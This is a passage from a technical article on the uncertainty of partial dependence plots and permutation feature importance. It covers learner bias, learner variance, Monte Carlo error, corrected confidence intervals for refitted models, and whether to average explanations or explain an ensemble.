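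The size of the bias can't be computed from the data, because $f$ is unknown. The held-out loss doesn't separate bias from noise. With a noise variance of 1, the model $2x_1$ in the table has an expected loss of $1 + 9 = 10$, and so would the true function if the noise variance were 10. If a learner that allows interactions lowers the loss from 10 to 2, the additive model was clearly missing something. But if no other learner gets below 10, that could mean that the rest is noise or that none of the learners could represent what was missing. Refitting the same learner doesn't reveal the bias either, since the average over refits approaches $\mathbb{E}_F[\hat f]$ and not $f$.

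### Losses other than squared error

The PD theorem does not depend on the loss used for evaluation, but the training loss matters because it determines what the learner estimates. A learner trained on absolute error estimates the median of the outcome, so for a skewed outcome it is a biased learner of $f$, even with unlimited data. Its PD plots show how the median depends on the feature.

For PFI, the result depends on the form of the loss. Take an outcome that is 0 or 1, a model that predicts probabilities, and the logarithmic loss. The derivation above goes through with one change:

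$$PFI_{\hat f,j} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}\Big(f(X),\ \log\frac{\hat f(X)}{1 - \hat f(X)} \,\Big|\, X_{-j}\Big)\Big].$$

Under log loss, this PFI is linear in the model's log-odds, and a learner with unbiased probabilities generally has biased log-odds. Suppose a feature is a fair coin flip and the true probability of $Y = 1$ is 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails. Half of the learner's models predict 0.98 and 0.02, and the other half predict 0.82 and 0.18, so the probabilities are unbiased. The true PFI is 0.88, but the models' average PFI is 1.08, because the overconfident models overstate the size of the log-odds by more than the cautious ones understate it. Under squared error (the Brier score), both values are 0.32.

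Absolute error has no such formula, and with this loss the true PFI can be negative even when the outcome depends on the feature. Let $X$ be a fair coin flip. For heads, $Y$ is 0 nine times out of ten and 20 otherwise, with mean 2. For tails, $Y$ is 3 nine times out of ten and $-17$ otherwise, with mean 1. The true function $f$, which returns these means, has a mean absolute error of 3.6. Shuffling $X$ reduces the error to 3.2, so the true PFI is $-0.4$. It makes more sense here to define the true PFI on the median function, because shuffling cannot reduce that function's expected error.

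The guarantee also fails when importance is reported as a ratio of losses, as Fisher and colleagues do. In the worked example with a noise variance of 1, the true ratio for $X_1$ is 9. An unbiased learner with an average variance of 1 has an expected loss of $1 + 1 = 2$ on real rows and $9 + 1 = 10$ on shuffled rows. The difference is still 8, but the ratio of the expected losses is 5, not 9.

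## The error split into parts: learner bias, learner variance and Monte Carlo error

The proofs about bias concern averages over many training runs. A researcher usually has one model and one set of held-out rows, and an estimate from these can be far off even when the learner is unbiased. The mean squared error measures how far off it typically is, as the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth over imagined repetitions of the whole study.

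### Two decompositions

Molnar and colleagues split the mean squared error of a model's PD at a point $x$ into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[(PD_{\hat f}(x) - PD_f(x))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_F[PD_{\hat f}(x)] - PD_f(x)\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_F\big[PD_{\hat f}(x)\big].$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the learner variance. The same equation holds for PFI.

Here the model's PD is an exact expectation over the other features. In practice an average over a set of rows $D$ takes its place, and Heiß and colleagues derived the mean squared error of that estimate:

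$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{PD}_{\hat f} - PD_f)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_F\mathbb{E}_{D|\hat f}[\widehat{PD}_{\hat f}] - PD_f\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_F\big(\mathbb{E}_{D|\hat f}[\widehat{PD}_{\hat f}]\big) + \mathbb{E}_F\big[\operatorname{Var}_{D|\hat f}(\widehat{PD}_{\hat f})\big].$$

The new last term is the Monte Carlo variance. No other terms appear because of the identity in the first section, where the error is the sum of Monte Carlo error, a deviation due to learner variance, and bias. Squaring that sum gives three squares and three cross products. On held-out rows, the Monte Carlo error averages to zero for every fixed model. The learner deviation averages to zero over models, and the bias is constant. The cross products therefore average to zero, leaving only the squares. The same argument works for PFI because it uses nothing specific to PD.

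On training rows, the Monte Carlo error may not average to zero because the model depends on those rows. If so, the bias term includes an extra estimation bias. Heiß and colleagues have no formula for the size of this extra bias, but it was negligible for PD in their simulations.

The numbers below come from the worked example, $f(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2x_3$ with independent standard normal features. Unless otherwise stated, they are large-sample approximations for a noise variance of 1, 100 training rows and 100 held-out rows.

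### Learner variance

Let $U(x, x_{-j}) = \hat f(x, x_{-j}) - \mathbb{E}_F[\hat f(x, x_{-j})]$ be the amount by which one model's prediction deviates from the learner's average prediction. The model's PD deviates from the learner-PD by the average of $U$ over the other features. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares (Jensen's inequality again), which gives a bound that Heiß and colleagues prove:

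$$\operatorname{Var}_F\big[PD_{\hat f}(x)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{X_{-j}}\big[\operatorname{Var}_F[\hat f(x, X_{-j})]\big].$$

The variance of a PD curve is at most the average variance of the predictions behind it. It is lower if a training sample pushes predictions up in some rows and down in others, because these deviations partly cancel. That average is taken over the marginal distribution of the other features, so when features are correlated it includes combinations with little training data.

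A least squares model with an intercept, the three features and the product $X_2X_3$ has nearly uncorrelated coefficients, each with a variance of about 0.01. At $X_2 = 1$, its predictions have an average variance of 0.05, but the PD of $X_2$ has a variance of only 0.02 because it is the sum of just the intercept and the coefficient of $X_2$.

PFI has a similar bound under squared error, provided that sampling is conditional or the features are independent. In that case the covariance formula from the previous section makes PFI linear in the model, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

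$$\operatorname{Var}_F\big[PFI_{\hat f,j}\big] \le 2\,PFI_{f,j}\,\mathbb{E}_X\big[\operatorname{Var}_F[\hat f(X)]\big].$$

The right-hand side of the bound has the true PFI as a factor, so an irrelevant feature has zero learner variance in its PFI but not in its PD. For $X_1$ the bound is $2 \cdot 8 \cdot 0.05 = 0.8$. The actual variance is 0.16, because the PFI of $X_1$ in this learner's models is 4 times the coefficient.

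### Monte Carlo error in a PD curve

For a fixed model, the estimated PD at $x$ is the mean of $n$ independent predictions, one for each held-out row. The variance of such a mean is the variance of a single prediction divided by $n$:

$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[\operatorname{Var}_{D|\hat f}(\widehat{PD}_{\hat f}(x))\big] = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_F\big[\operatorname{Var}[\hat f(x, X_{-j}) \mid \hat f\,]\big].$$

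The variance on the right is the spread of the individual conditional expectation curves at $x$. The standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many rows.

As the first section mentioned, this error can tilt the flat PD curve of $X_2$ even when we know $f$ exactly. The estimate is then

$$\widehat{PD}_{f,2}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(2x_1^{(i)} + 3x\,x_3^{(i)}\big) = 2\bar x_1 + 3\bar x_3\,x,$$

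where $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_3$ are sample means. With 100 rows the slope has a standard error of 0.3, so about one sample in three gives a slope steeper than that, upwards or downwards. Between $x = -2$ and $x = 2$ a slope of 0.3 adds up to a rise of 1.2, which a reader could easily take for a weak effect. Plotting the individual curves would be a good check here, because their slopes range from strongly negative to strongly positive.

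For $X_1$, the error is 3 times the sample mean of $x_2x_3$. Its standard error is also 0.3, but the error affects only the height of the line. Centring the curve, which means subtracting its average over the values of the feature, removes this error.

Heiß and colleagues show that the same is true for any feature without interactions in the model. To see why, write the model as

$$\hat f(x, x_{-j}) = g(x) + h(x_{-j}) + q(x, x_{-j}),$$

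where $g$ and $q$ average to zero over $X_j$, and $q$ is the interaction part. Row $i$'s individual curve has the average $h(x_{-j}^{(i)})$, so centring it leaves $g(x) + q(x, x_{-j}^{(i)})$. If there are no interactions, $q$ is zero and every row has the same centred curve. A single row would then be enough to compute the centred PD exactly. Otherwise the Monte Carlo variance of the centred PD is $\operatorname{Var}[q(x, X_{-j})]/n$. For $X_2$ in the example this is $9x^2/n$.

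The Monte Carlo error of a centred PD depends on the interactions in the model. If an ensemble of trees has learned an interaction that $f$ does not have, its centred PD still has Monte Carlo error.

### Three layers of randomness in PFI

Centring does nothing for PFI, which compares predictions with outcomes in individual rows. Its estimate depends on the training sample, on the test rows, and on how the shuffles happen to fall. Applying the law of total variance twice separates them:

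$$\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{PFI}) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\widehat{PFI} \mid \hat f\,]\big)}_{\text{training sample}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\widehat{PFI} \mid \hat f, D] \mid \hat f\,\big)\big]}_{\text{test rows}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{PFI} \mid \hat f, D)\big]}_{\text{shuffles}}.$$

The last two terms together are the Monte Carlo variance. For $X_1$ we can work them out by hand, using $f$ as the model. Replacing $x_1$ by $\tilde x_1$ in a row with noise $\varepsilon$ changes the squared error by

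$$4(x_1 - \tilde x_1)^2 + 4\varepsilon(x_1 - \tilde x_1).$$

The average of this over the rows and all possible shuffles is $8V + 4C$, where $V$ is the sample variance of $X_1$ in the test rows and $C$ is its sample covariance with the noise. Both vary from one test set to the next. With noise variance $s^2$, the variance of $8V + 4C$ is about $(128 + 16s^2)/n$, and more shuffles do not reduce it. Using $K$ random shuffles instead of all of them adds about $(64 + 16s^2)/(nK)$ to the variance.

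The table gives the resulting standard errors, together with the contribution of the training sample for the least-squares learner above.

| Source of randomness | PFI of $X_1$ (true value 8) | PFI of $X_2$ (true value 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample (100 rows) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Test rows (100 rows) | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Shuffles, if $K = 1$ | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Shuffles, if $K = 30$ | 0.2 | 0.7 |

With 30 shuffles, nearly all the remaining error for both features comes from the test rows. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, found the same pattern in a simulation. They used the true function as the model, which removes error from training, and computed PFI 100 times for each combination of test-set size and number of shuffles. The standard deviation hardly changed with the number of shuffles but fell as the number of test rows increased.

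Averaging over all permutations removes the Monte Carlo error from random shuffling. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) defines an estimate that averages over all $n!$ permutations, and *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) presents the usual random shuffles as an approximation to it. The average can be computed without going through every permutation, which would be infeasible even for 100 rows. Across all permutations, every value lands in every row equally often, so the average equals the one over all $n^2$ combinations of a row with a value. For 100 rows, that takes 10,000 predictions per feature.

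A plain shuffle also biases the estimate slightly. On average, one row keeps its own value, so the expected estimate is $(n-1)/n$ times the model-PFI, which is 1% too low for 100 rows. The estimator of Fisher and colleagues avoids this bias by never pairing a row with its own value.

### The same missing term in both decompositions

The parts can combine differently depending on the learner. The table gives each part's contribution to the mean squared error for $X_2$ under the least-squares learner above and under a learner that leaves out the product $X_2X_3$. PFI is averaged over all pairs of different rows.

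| Estimate for $X_2$ | Squared bias | Learner variance | Monte Carlo variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD slope, product included | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| PD slope, product left out | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| PFI, product included | 0 | 0.36 | 17 |
| PFI, product left out | 324 | 0 | 0.3 |

Leaving out the product makes the PD slope less reliable, although the first section showed that it does not bias the slope. The missing interaction acts as extra noise during training, which raises the learner variance from 0.01 to 0.28. The Monte Carlo variance disappears because a model without interactions gives every row the same centred curve. A researcher who looked only at the spread between rows would therefore prefer the learner without the product, even though its typical slope error is 0.53, compared with 0.32 for the learner with the product.

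For PFI, the missing term causes a bias of 18. The learner variance is zero because every model without the product has the same PFI for $X_2$, as the first section showed.

### The spread that software reports

Common software measures only the variation from shuffling. In the Python library scikit-learn, `importances_std` is the standard deviation over repeated shuffles, according to the documentation page *sklearn.inspection.permutation importance*. The model and the test rows stay the same. In R, the package iml reports the 5% and 95% quantiles over the repetitions, according to the documentation of its function *FeatureImp*. The package vip reports the standard deviation of the individual shuffle scores, according to its page on koalaverse.

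This standard deviation measures variation between single shuffles, so it does not shrink with more shuffles. For $X_1$ it would be about 0.9 with either 10 shuffles or 1,000. Dividing it by the square root of the number of shuffles gives the standard error of their average, about 0.2 for 30 shuffles. Neither number estimates the test-row error of 1.2, although 0.9 happens to be closer.

scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* gives an example with a diabetes dataset that lists a feature only if its mean importance exceeds twice the standard deviation over shuffles. The top feature has an importance of 0.204 with a standard deviation of 0.050 over 30 shuffles. This rule makes sense for screening. Suppose a linear model gives an irrelevant feature, independent of all the others, a coefficient $b$ by chance. Under squared error, its mean importance over many shuffles is $2b$ times the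 sample covariance between the feature and the part of the outcome that the rest of the model leaves unexplained. The standard deviation over shuffles is almost exactly the standard error of that quantity when there is no true association. The rule is then a permutation test, and an irrelevant feature passes it only about 2% of the time.

That argument applies to deciding whether a feature's importance is zero. It does not justify using the standard deviation as an error bar for the size of a relevant feature's importance. It also fails for correlated features, because their marginal PFI can be too high even when they are irrelevant.

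Neuhof and Benjamini point out that PFI is both the mean of the results of several shuffles and the mean of the loss changes in individual rows. The value is the same either way, but the spread between shuffles measures shuffle randomness, while the spread between rows mostly measures the uncertainty from the test rows. An interval that includes the uncertainty from the test rows needs the loss change in each row, which the software above does not use to calculate its spread. Of the nine packages that Burk and colleagues compare, only vimp, the Python package fippy and their own xplainfi offer confidence intervals or tests.

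### Confidence intervals for a fixed model

Molnar and colleagues build their intervals from the spread between rows. For a model evaluated on $n$ held-out rows, they estimate the variances as

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}\big(\widehat{PD}(x)\big) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\hat f(x, x_{-j}^{(i)}) - \widehat{PD}(x)\big)^2,$$

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}\big(\widehat{PFI}\big) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(L^{(i)} - \widehat{PFI}\big)^2,$$

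where $L^{(i)}$ is the average loss in row $i$ over its replacement values, minus its original loss. The interval is the estimate plus or minus $t\sqrt{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}}$, where $t$ is a quantile of the t-distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval and 100 rows, $t$ is 1.98.

For PD the result is a pointwise band, which covers the model-PD with 95% probability at each $x$, but not the whole curve at once. The band includes uncertainty about the height of the curve. With $f$ as the model, the band for $X_1$ extends 0.6 above and below the line at every $x$, although the slope is exactly right. Centring each row's curve before applying the formula gives a band for the shape. The band for $X_1$ then has no width, and the one for $X_2$ extends about $0.6\,|x|$ to each side.

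The PFI formula is valid if the values $L^{(i)}$ are independent, as they are when each row gets its own fresh draws as replacements. A shuffle instead takes the replacements from the test rows themselves, so the rows share them. With many shuffles, the estimate for $X_1$ is $8V + 4C$. Half of the $8V$ comes from the rows' own values and half from the replacements. The half from the replacements is the same in every row, so it adds nothing to the spread between rows, but it varies between test sets. The formula therefore gives a variance of $48/n$, while the actual variance is $144/n$. With 100 rows, the standard error comes out as 0.7 instead of 1.2. In large samples, the nominal 95% interval covers the model-PFI only about 74% of the time. The shortfall is proportionally smaller for $X_2$, where the formula gives a standard error of 3.4 instead of 4.1.

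The standard variance formula for averages over pairs corrects this. It adds to each $L^{(i)}$ the average loss over the other rows when row $i$'s value of $X_j$ replaces theirs, then uses the variance of these sums.

Even a correct interval of this kind covers only Monte Carlo error. *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (2019) distinguishes an interval for the wider data distribution from one for the randomness of permutation on a fixed dataset, but both concern a single model. A single model is the right target for an auditor of a lender's scoring model, provided the test rows resemble the applicants the lender scores.

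The ecologist who wants the true PFI can't use the interval in the same way. With 10,000 test rows, the corrected interval for $X_1$ extends only 0.24 to each side of the estimate, but a model trained on 100 rows typically has a PFI 0.4 away from the true value. If the learner leaves out the product term, the interval for $X_2$ is narrow and lies around 0, which is the correct PFI for the model but is 18 away from the true PFI.

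Adding test rows cannot reveal learner bias or learner variance. Some models, such as linear regressions and Gaussian processes, come with an estimate of their own variance. For most others, estimating the learner variance requires retraining the model.

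## Refitting the model and correcting the variance

Molnar and colleagues train the learner several times, compute the PD or PFI of each model, and average the results. The average estimates the learner-PD or learner-PFI, and the spread between the refits reflects learner variance. Ideally, every refit would use a fresh dataset. Most researchers have only one dataset, so their refits share rows, and the usual formula for the variance of an average makes the confidence intervals far too narrow.

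### The procedure

1. Draw a training set from the $n$ available rows. Subsampling takes $n_1$ rows without replacement, for example 63.2% of them. The bootstrap draws $n$ rows with replacement, which gives 63.2% of the distinct rows on average. Either way, $n_2$ rows are left out.
2. Train a new model on the training set.
3. Compute the PD or PFI of this model on the left-out rows, and call the result $\hat\theta_d$. For PD, do this at every grid point.
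4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are $m$ results, and average them to get $\bar\theta$.
5. Compute the sample variance of the results, $S^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{d=1}^m (\hat\theta_d - \bar\theta)^2$, and estimate the variance of the average as $\left(\frac{1}{m} + c\right) S^2$.
6. Report the interval $\bar\theta \pm t\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{m} + c\right) S^2}$, where $t$ is a quantile of the t-distribution with $m - 1$ degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval and 15 refits, $t$ is 2.14.

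The constant $c$ is zero if every refit has its own fresh data, which is possible in a simulation. For refits from a single dataset, Molnar and colleagues set $c$ to $n_2/n_1$. Because each refit also has its own left-out rows, the interval includes Monte Carlo error as well as learner variance. For PD, the interval is again a pointwise band. Refitting also uses the data well, because with 15 refits only about one row in 1,000 appears in every training set and so never serves as a test row.

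### Why the spread between refits is too small

If the noise in one dataset happens to rise with $X_1$, most refits will overestimate the importance of $X_1$, because they all draw on the same rows. Their average will be too high, but the spread between them won't reflect this error, because most of them err in the same direction.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out the effect for estimates of a learner's prediction error. Let each of the $m$ results have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $r$ now be the correlation between the results of any two refits. The variance of the average consists of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, all divided by $m^2$:

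$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar\theta) = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right).$$

The sample variance measures only what differs between refits, so its expectation is $\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \sigma^2(1-r)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar\theta) = \mathbb{E}[S^2]\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{r}{1-r}\right).$$

The usual formula, $S^2/m$, omits the term $r/(1-r)$. It would be right if the refits were uncorrelated.

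The correlation $r$ is unknown, so Nadeau and Bengio replace it with a guess. They treat the loss on a test row as if it depended only on that row and the size of the training set, not on which rows the model trained on. Two refits are then correlated only because they share test rows. If each refit leaves out $n_2$ of $n$ rows at random, on average a share $n_2/n$ of one refit's test rows also appears in the other's. This share is the correlation $r$, so $r/(1-r)$ becomes $n_2/n_1$. Their derivation also allows the loss to be a difference between two losses, as in PFI.

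With 15 refits and a split of 63.2% to 36.8%, the factor in front of $S^2$ rises from $1/15 = 0.067$ to $0.067 + 0.582 = 0.649$. The interval becomes $\sqrt{0.649/0.067} \approx 3.1$ times as wide. The table gives the distance from the estimate to either end of a 95% interval, in multiples of $S$.

| Refits | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| 15 | 0.55 | 1.73 |
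| 30 | 0.37 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 1.50 |

The width of the uncorrected interval shrinks towards zero as we add refits, although the data stay the same. The worked example is $f(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2x_3$ with noise variance 1. With a dataset of 100 rows in all, least squares with the product term included has a learner-PFI of 8 for $X_1$. After 1,000 refits, the uncorrected interval extends only about 0.09 to each side of the average, but the average is typically about 1.4 away from 8. More refits can't reduce that error, because it comes from the 100 rows.

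### When the assumed correlation is wrong

The guess for $r$ ignores the differences between training sets, which is odd for a method meant to account for learner variance. Molnar and colleagues describe the assumption as being that the correlation depends only on how many training rows two refits share, not on which ones. They call this assumption "usually wrong" but still recommend the correction as the best available.

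Refits can be correlated through shared training rows as well as shared test rows, because models that share training rows resemble each other. They can also be correlated when a row that trains one model tests another. If noise in that row inflates the first model's coefficient, it also inflates the importance measured for the second model.

How much this matters depends on the estimate. The next table compares the assumed correlation with the actual one for least squares with the product term, using large-sample approximations. PFI is averaged over all shuffles. The "width needed" columns give the factor by which the corrected interval would have to be widened to be right.

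| Estimate | Actual $r$, 63.2/36.8 split (assumed: 0.37) | Width needed, 15 refits | Actual $r$, 90/10 split (assumed: 0.10) | Width needed, 25 refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD slope of $X_1$ | 0.63 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 7.7 |
| PD slope of $X_2$ | 0.38 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 1.04 |
| PFI of $X_1$ | 0.46 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| PFI of $X_2$ | 0.39 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 1.03 |

The correction works well for three of the four estimates, whose error comes mostly from the test rows, as the correction assumes. The exception is the PD slope of $X_1$, which equals a fitted coefficient and so doesn't depend on the test rows. Two refits are correlated through their training rows, of which they share 63.2% or 90%, so the corrected interval is too narrow, and with a 90/10 split it is nearly useless. I expect the same problem for the centred PD of any stable model in which the feature has no interactions.

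For such an estimate, the right value is $r = n_1/n$, which makes the correction $n_1/n_2$ instead of $n_2/n_1$. The delete-d jackknife, a classical variance estimate that also leaves out groups of rows, uses the same factor. The jackknife relies on the estimate changing smoothly with the data, which is reasonable for a regression coefficient but not for a deep decision tree. A tree can change a lot when a few rows change, and learners that use random numbers add variation that no two refits share. Both effects lower $r$, so Nadeau and Bengio's correction can also make intervals too wide, as Molnar and colleagues sometimes found for trees.

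The correlation also depends on the noise variance. If this variance is 10 instead of 1 in the worked example, the correlation for the PFI of $X_1$ rises to 0.74 with the 63.2/36.8 split, and the corrected interval is less than half as wide as it should be.

It may be hard to estimate $r$ from the data without bias. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of that variance is unbiased for every data distribution. K-fold cross-validation divides the data into $K$ parts and refits the model without each part in turn, so its refits overlap in a similar way. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, compared 13 kinds of interval for prediction error. Among practical methods, they found proofs of validity only for some that use a single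 split or K-fold cross-validation, and the corrected interval for subsampled refits has no such proof.

Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a variance estimate that doesn't require guessing $r$. It splits the data at random into two halves, runs the whole refitting procedure on each, and takes half the squared difference between the two averages. The halves have no rows in common, so this is an unbiased estimate of the variance for a dataset half as large. Variance is usually higher with less data, so the resulting interval tends to be too wide. To get a stable value, they average over about ten random splits, which takes 300 extra training runs with 15 refits per half. The test sets keep their size $n_2$, so each half has $n/2 - n_2$ rows left for training, which is 40% of the full dataset with a 90/10 split but only 13% with a 63.2/36.8 split.

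### Choosing the settings

*Bootstrap or subsampling.* Molnar and colleagues recommend the bootstrap to researchers who want more cautious intervals, because it made them wider. For a regression coefficient in large samples, the spread between bootstrap refits is about equal to the coefficient's standard error for all $n$ rows. The spread between subsampled refits is only 0.76 times as large, because each subsample contains 63.2% of the rows without duplicates. After the same correction, the bootstrap interval is therefore about 1.3 times as wide as the subsampling interval. For the PD slope of $X_1$, the extra width makes up for much of the shortfall in the table.

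Nadeau and Bengio tried up to 25 refits, but going beyond 15 hardly improved the power of their tests. Molnar and colleagues tried between 2 and 30 and settled on about 15. With fewer than ten, their intervals were wide and the averages unstable, and beyond about 20 the intervals hardly got any narrower. Coverage became slightly worse as they added refits. This is expected when the guess for $r$ is too low, because the $1/m$ term is correct whatever $r$ is, and as it shrinks, the term that depends on $r$, which is wrong, makes up more of the total.

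The refits train on $n_1$ rows, so they estimate the learner-PD or learner-PFI for that sample size rather than for $n$. A learner whose bias falls as the sample grows will look worse than it would with all the data. Larger training sets reduce this problem, and Nadeau and Bengio considered it normal for the training set to be 5 or 10 times as large as the test set. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues now recommend 25 subsamples with 90% of the rows for training, according to a software paper that Burk and colleagues published in March 2026. That advice comes from work on prediction error, where the test rows often dominate the uncertainty. It should carry over to many importance estimates, but the 7.7 in the table is a reason to check it before adopting it for PD plots.

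Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues define the learner broadly enough to include model selection and tuning, so by their definition each refit should repeat the tuning using only its own training rows. If a researcher tunes once on the full dataset and then refits with fixed settings, the left-out rows have already influenced the settings, and the refits differ less than complete runs of the procedure would. Molnar and colleagues warn that the bootstrap needs extra care here. Tuning usually splits the training rows again, and copies of the same row can end up on both sides of that split, which favours settings that let the model memorise rows.

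Refitting the model 15 times with fixed settings takes 15 training runs. If each refit also compares 50 settings by five-fold cross-validation, it takes 250 runs for the comparison and one for the final fit, so the total is $15 \cdot (250 + 1) = 3{,}765$ runs. The same refits can be used for every feature and for both partial dependence plots and permutation feature importance. Repeated nested cross-validation, which Molnar and colleagues consider a promising way to estimate the variance properly, can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as their own method.

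None of these settings changes the target from the learner to the data-generating process. An example from Burk and colleagues illustrates the difference. They simulated 5,000 rows with the outcome $2X_1 + X_3$ plus noise, and a feature $X_2$ that has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$ but no effect of its own. They trained XGBoost on ten subsamples and measured importance as the drop in $R^2$, the share of variance explained. The importance of $X_2$ was 0.0011, with a corrected 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0017. The true importance is exactly zero, since the true function doesn't depend on $X_2$. XGBoost does seem to rely on $X_2$ a little, and the interval describes that reliance. (The importance of $X_1$ was 1.62, so nobody would mistake $X_2$ for a major influence.)

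### Averaging explanations or averaging models

After 15 refits, a researcher could also average the models' predictions and compute PD or PFI once for the combined model, called an ensemble. If all models use the same rows, the ensemble's PD curve is the same as the average of the 15 separate curves, because PD is an average of predictions and the order of averaging over rows and models doesn't matter. If each model uses its own left-out rows, the two curves differ only by Monte Carlo error.

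For PFI under squared error, the two can differ. Let $\bar f$ be the average of $B$ models $\hat f_1, \dots, \hat f_B$, and let $D(x)$ be the variance of their $B$ predictions at $x$. In any row, the average squared error of the models equals the squared error of $\bar f$ plus $D$. Applying this to shuffled and real rows and subtracting gives

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} PFI_{\hat f_b,j} = PFI_{\bar f,j} + \mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde X)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D(X)\big].$$

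Averaging the explanations therefore adds the amount by which disagreement between models is greater on shuffled rows than on real ones. Under conditional sampling, or with independent features, shuffled and real rows have the same distribution, so the two disagreement terms cancel. The covariance formula for conditional PFI implies the same result because the formula is linear in the model.

With dependent features and marginal sampling, the terms don't cancel. The earlier least-squares example has two features with a correlation of 0.9, a noise variance of 1 and 100 rows. Models trained on subsamples of 63 of those rows have PFIs that are about 0.135 too high on average. Averaging many such models gives nearly the same model as training once on all 100 rows, and the averaged model's PFI is only about 0.085 too high. Measuring the averaged model's PFI requires test rows that none of the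 models trained on.

The two standard versions of permutation importance for random forests differ in the same way. The tree-by-tree procedure described in the first section averages the explanations of single trees, while model-agnostic software shuffles the inputs of the whole forest and so explains the ensemble. Single trees differ from each other far more than whole forests do, so the choice between the two versions may matter a lot when features are correlated.

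Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue for explaining the ensemble rather than averaging its members' explanations. Their strongest results concern two importance measures other than PFI. LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) trains a second model without the feature and compares the two models' losses, while SAGE averages a feature's contribution to predictive performance over all subsets of the other features. The leading error in LOCO is the excess loss (loss above that of the true function) of the model without the feature minus that of the full model. Averaging the models reduces these excess losses, but averaging LOCO values does not.

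For LOCO under squared error, Paillard and colleagues state that explaining an ensemble of $B$ models multiplies the leading error by $\rho + (1-\rho)/B$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the predictions of two models. With ten models and $\rho = 0.5$, the factor is 0.55. The proof leaves out the squared biases of the full and reduced learners, which cancel only if they are equal. The factor therefore applies to the error from variance, and averaging more models does not remove the rest.

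They tested this on three simulated functions with 20 features, using neural networks and decision trees, and took the importance estimated from 100,000 rows as the truth. For LOCO and SAGE, explaining the ensemble gave smaller errors and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. They also used breast cancer data with 10 genes that earlier research had linked to the cancer's subtypes and 40 others whose values they had shuffled across patients, so they knew which genes should matter. Ranking the genes by the ensemble's LOCO values found the 10 linked genes sooner. In UK Biobank data on 46,382 people, an ensemble of ten models predicted body mass index from blood proteins with an $R^2$ of 0.62, while single models averaged 0.54. The ensemble's LOCO values also highlighted proteins involved in insulin regulation, for which the averaged values' error bars largely overlapped with zero.

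For conditional and ordinary PFI, the choice made almost no difference in the simulations, even though the ensembles predicted much better than their members. Paillard and colleagues attribute this to PFI using the same model on both sides of the subtraction, so the squared terms cancel and the error depends on the model only linearly. For conditional PFI, this agrees with the covariance formula. For ordinary PFI, they also assume that every combination of feature values has a density above some positive minimum. This guarantees that shuffled rows can occur in the real data, but not that they are as common there as after shuffling, so the $D$ terms remain when features are dependent.

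Their simulations could hardly have shown this, because the features were independent in one and had a correlation of only 0.3 in the other two. In the least-squares example, the bias is about 43 times as large at a correlation of 0.9 as at 0.3. I would therefore not conclude that the choice is unimportant for PFI in general.

The loss function can also matter. In the earlier coin-flip example with log loss, the models' average PFI is 1.08, while the true value is 0.88. An ensemble of equal numbers of the overconfident and cautious models predicts the true probabilities, so its PFI equals the true value.

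The choice between averaging explanations and explaining an ensemble depends on the target. Averaging explanations estimates the learner-PFI, whereas the PFI of an ensemble is the model-PFI of that ensemble alone. If the aim is the true PFI, the ensemble is usually the better choice, since its expected squared error is never higher than the average of its members'. To estimate how much the ensemble would vary, a researcher has to treat "train ten models and average them" as the learner and refit all of it, so 15 refits take 150 training runs. The spread between the members of one ensemble does not measure this variation.

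Averaging models doesn't reduce learner bias either, because the ensemble has the same expected predictions as its members. An average of additive models is also additive, so in the worked example it still gives $X_2$ an importance of 0 instead of 18, however many models are averaged.

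## Simulations that measure each source of error

In a March 2026 study, Heiß and colleagues measured the parts of the error in simulations where they chose the true function $f$. The study covers PD but not PFI, for which the evidence is more scattered.

### The design

They used three functions:

$$f_1 = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2 + x_1x_2,$$
$$f_2 = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20\big(x_3 - \tfrac12\big)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5,$$
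$$f_3 = \big(x_1^2 + 2\cos(\theta_1 - \theta_2)\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2\big)^{1/2}.$$

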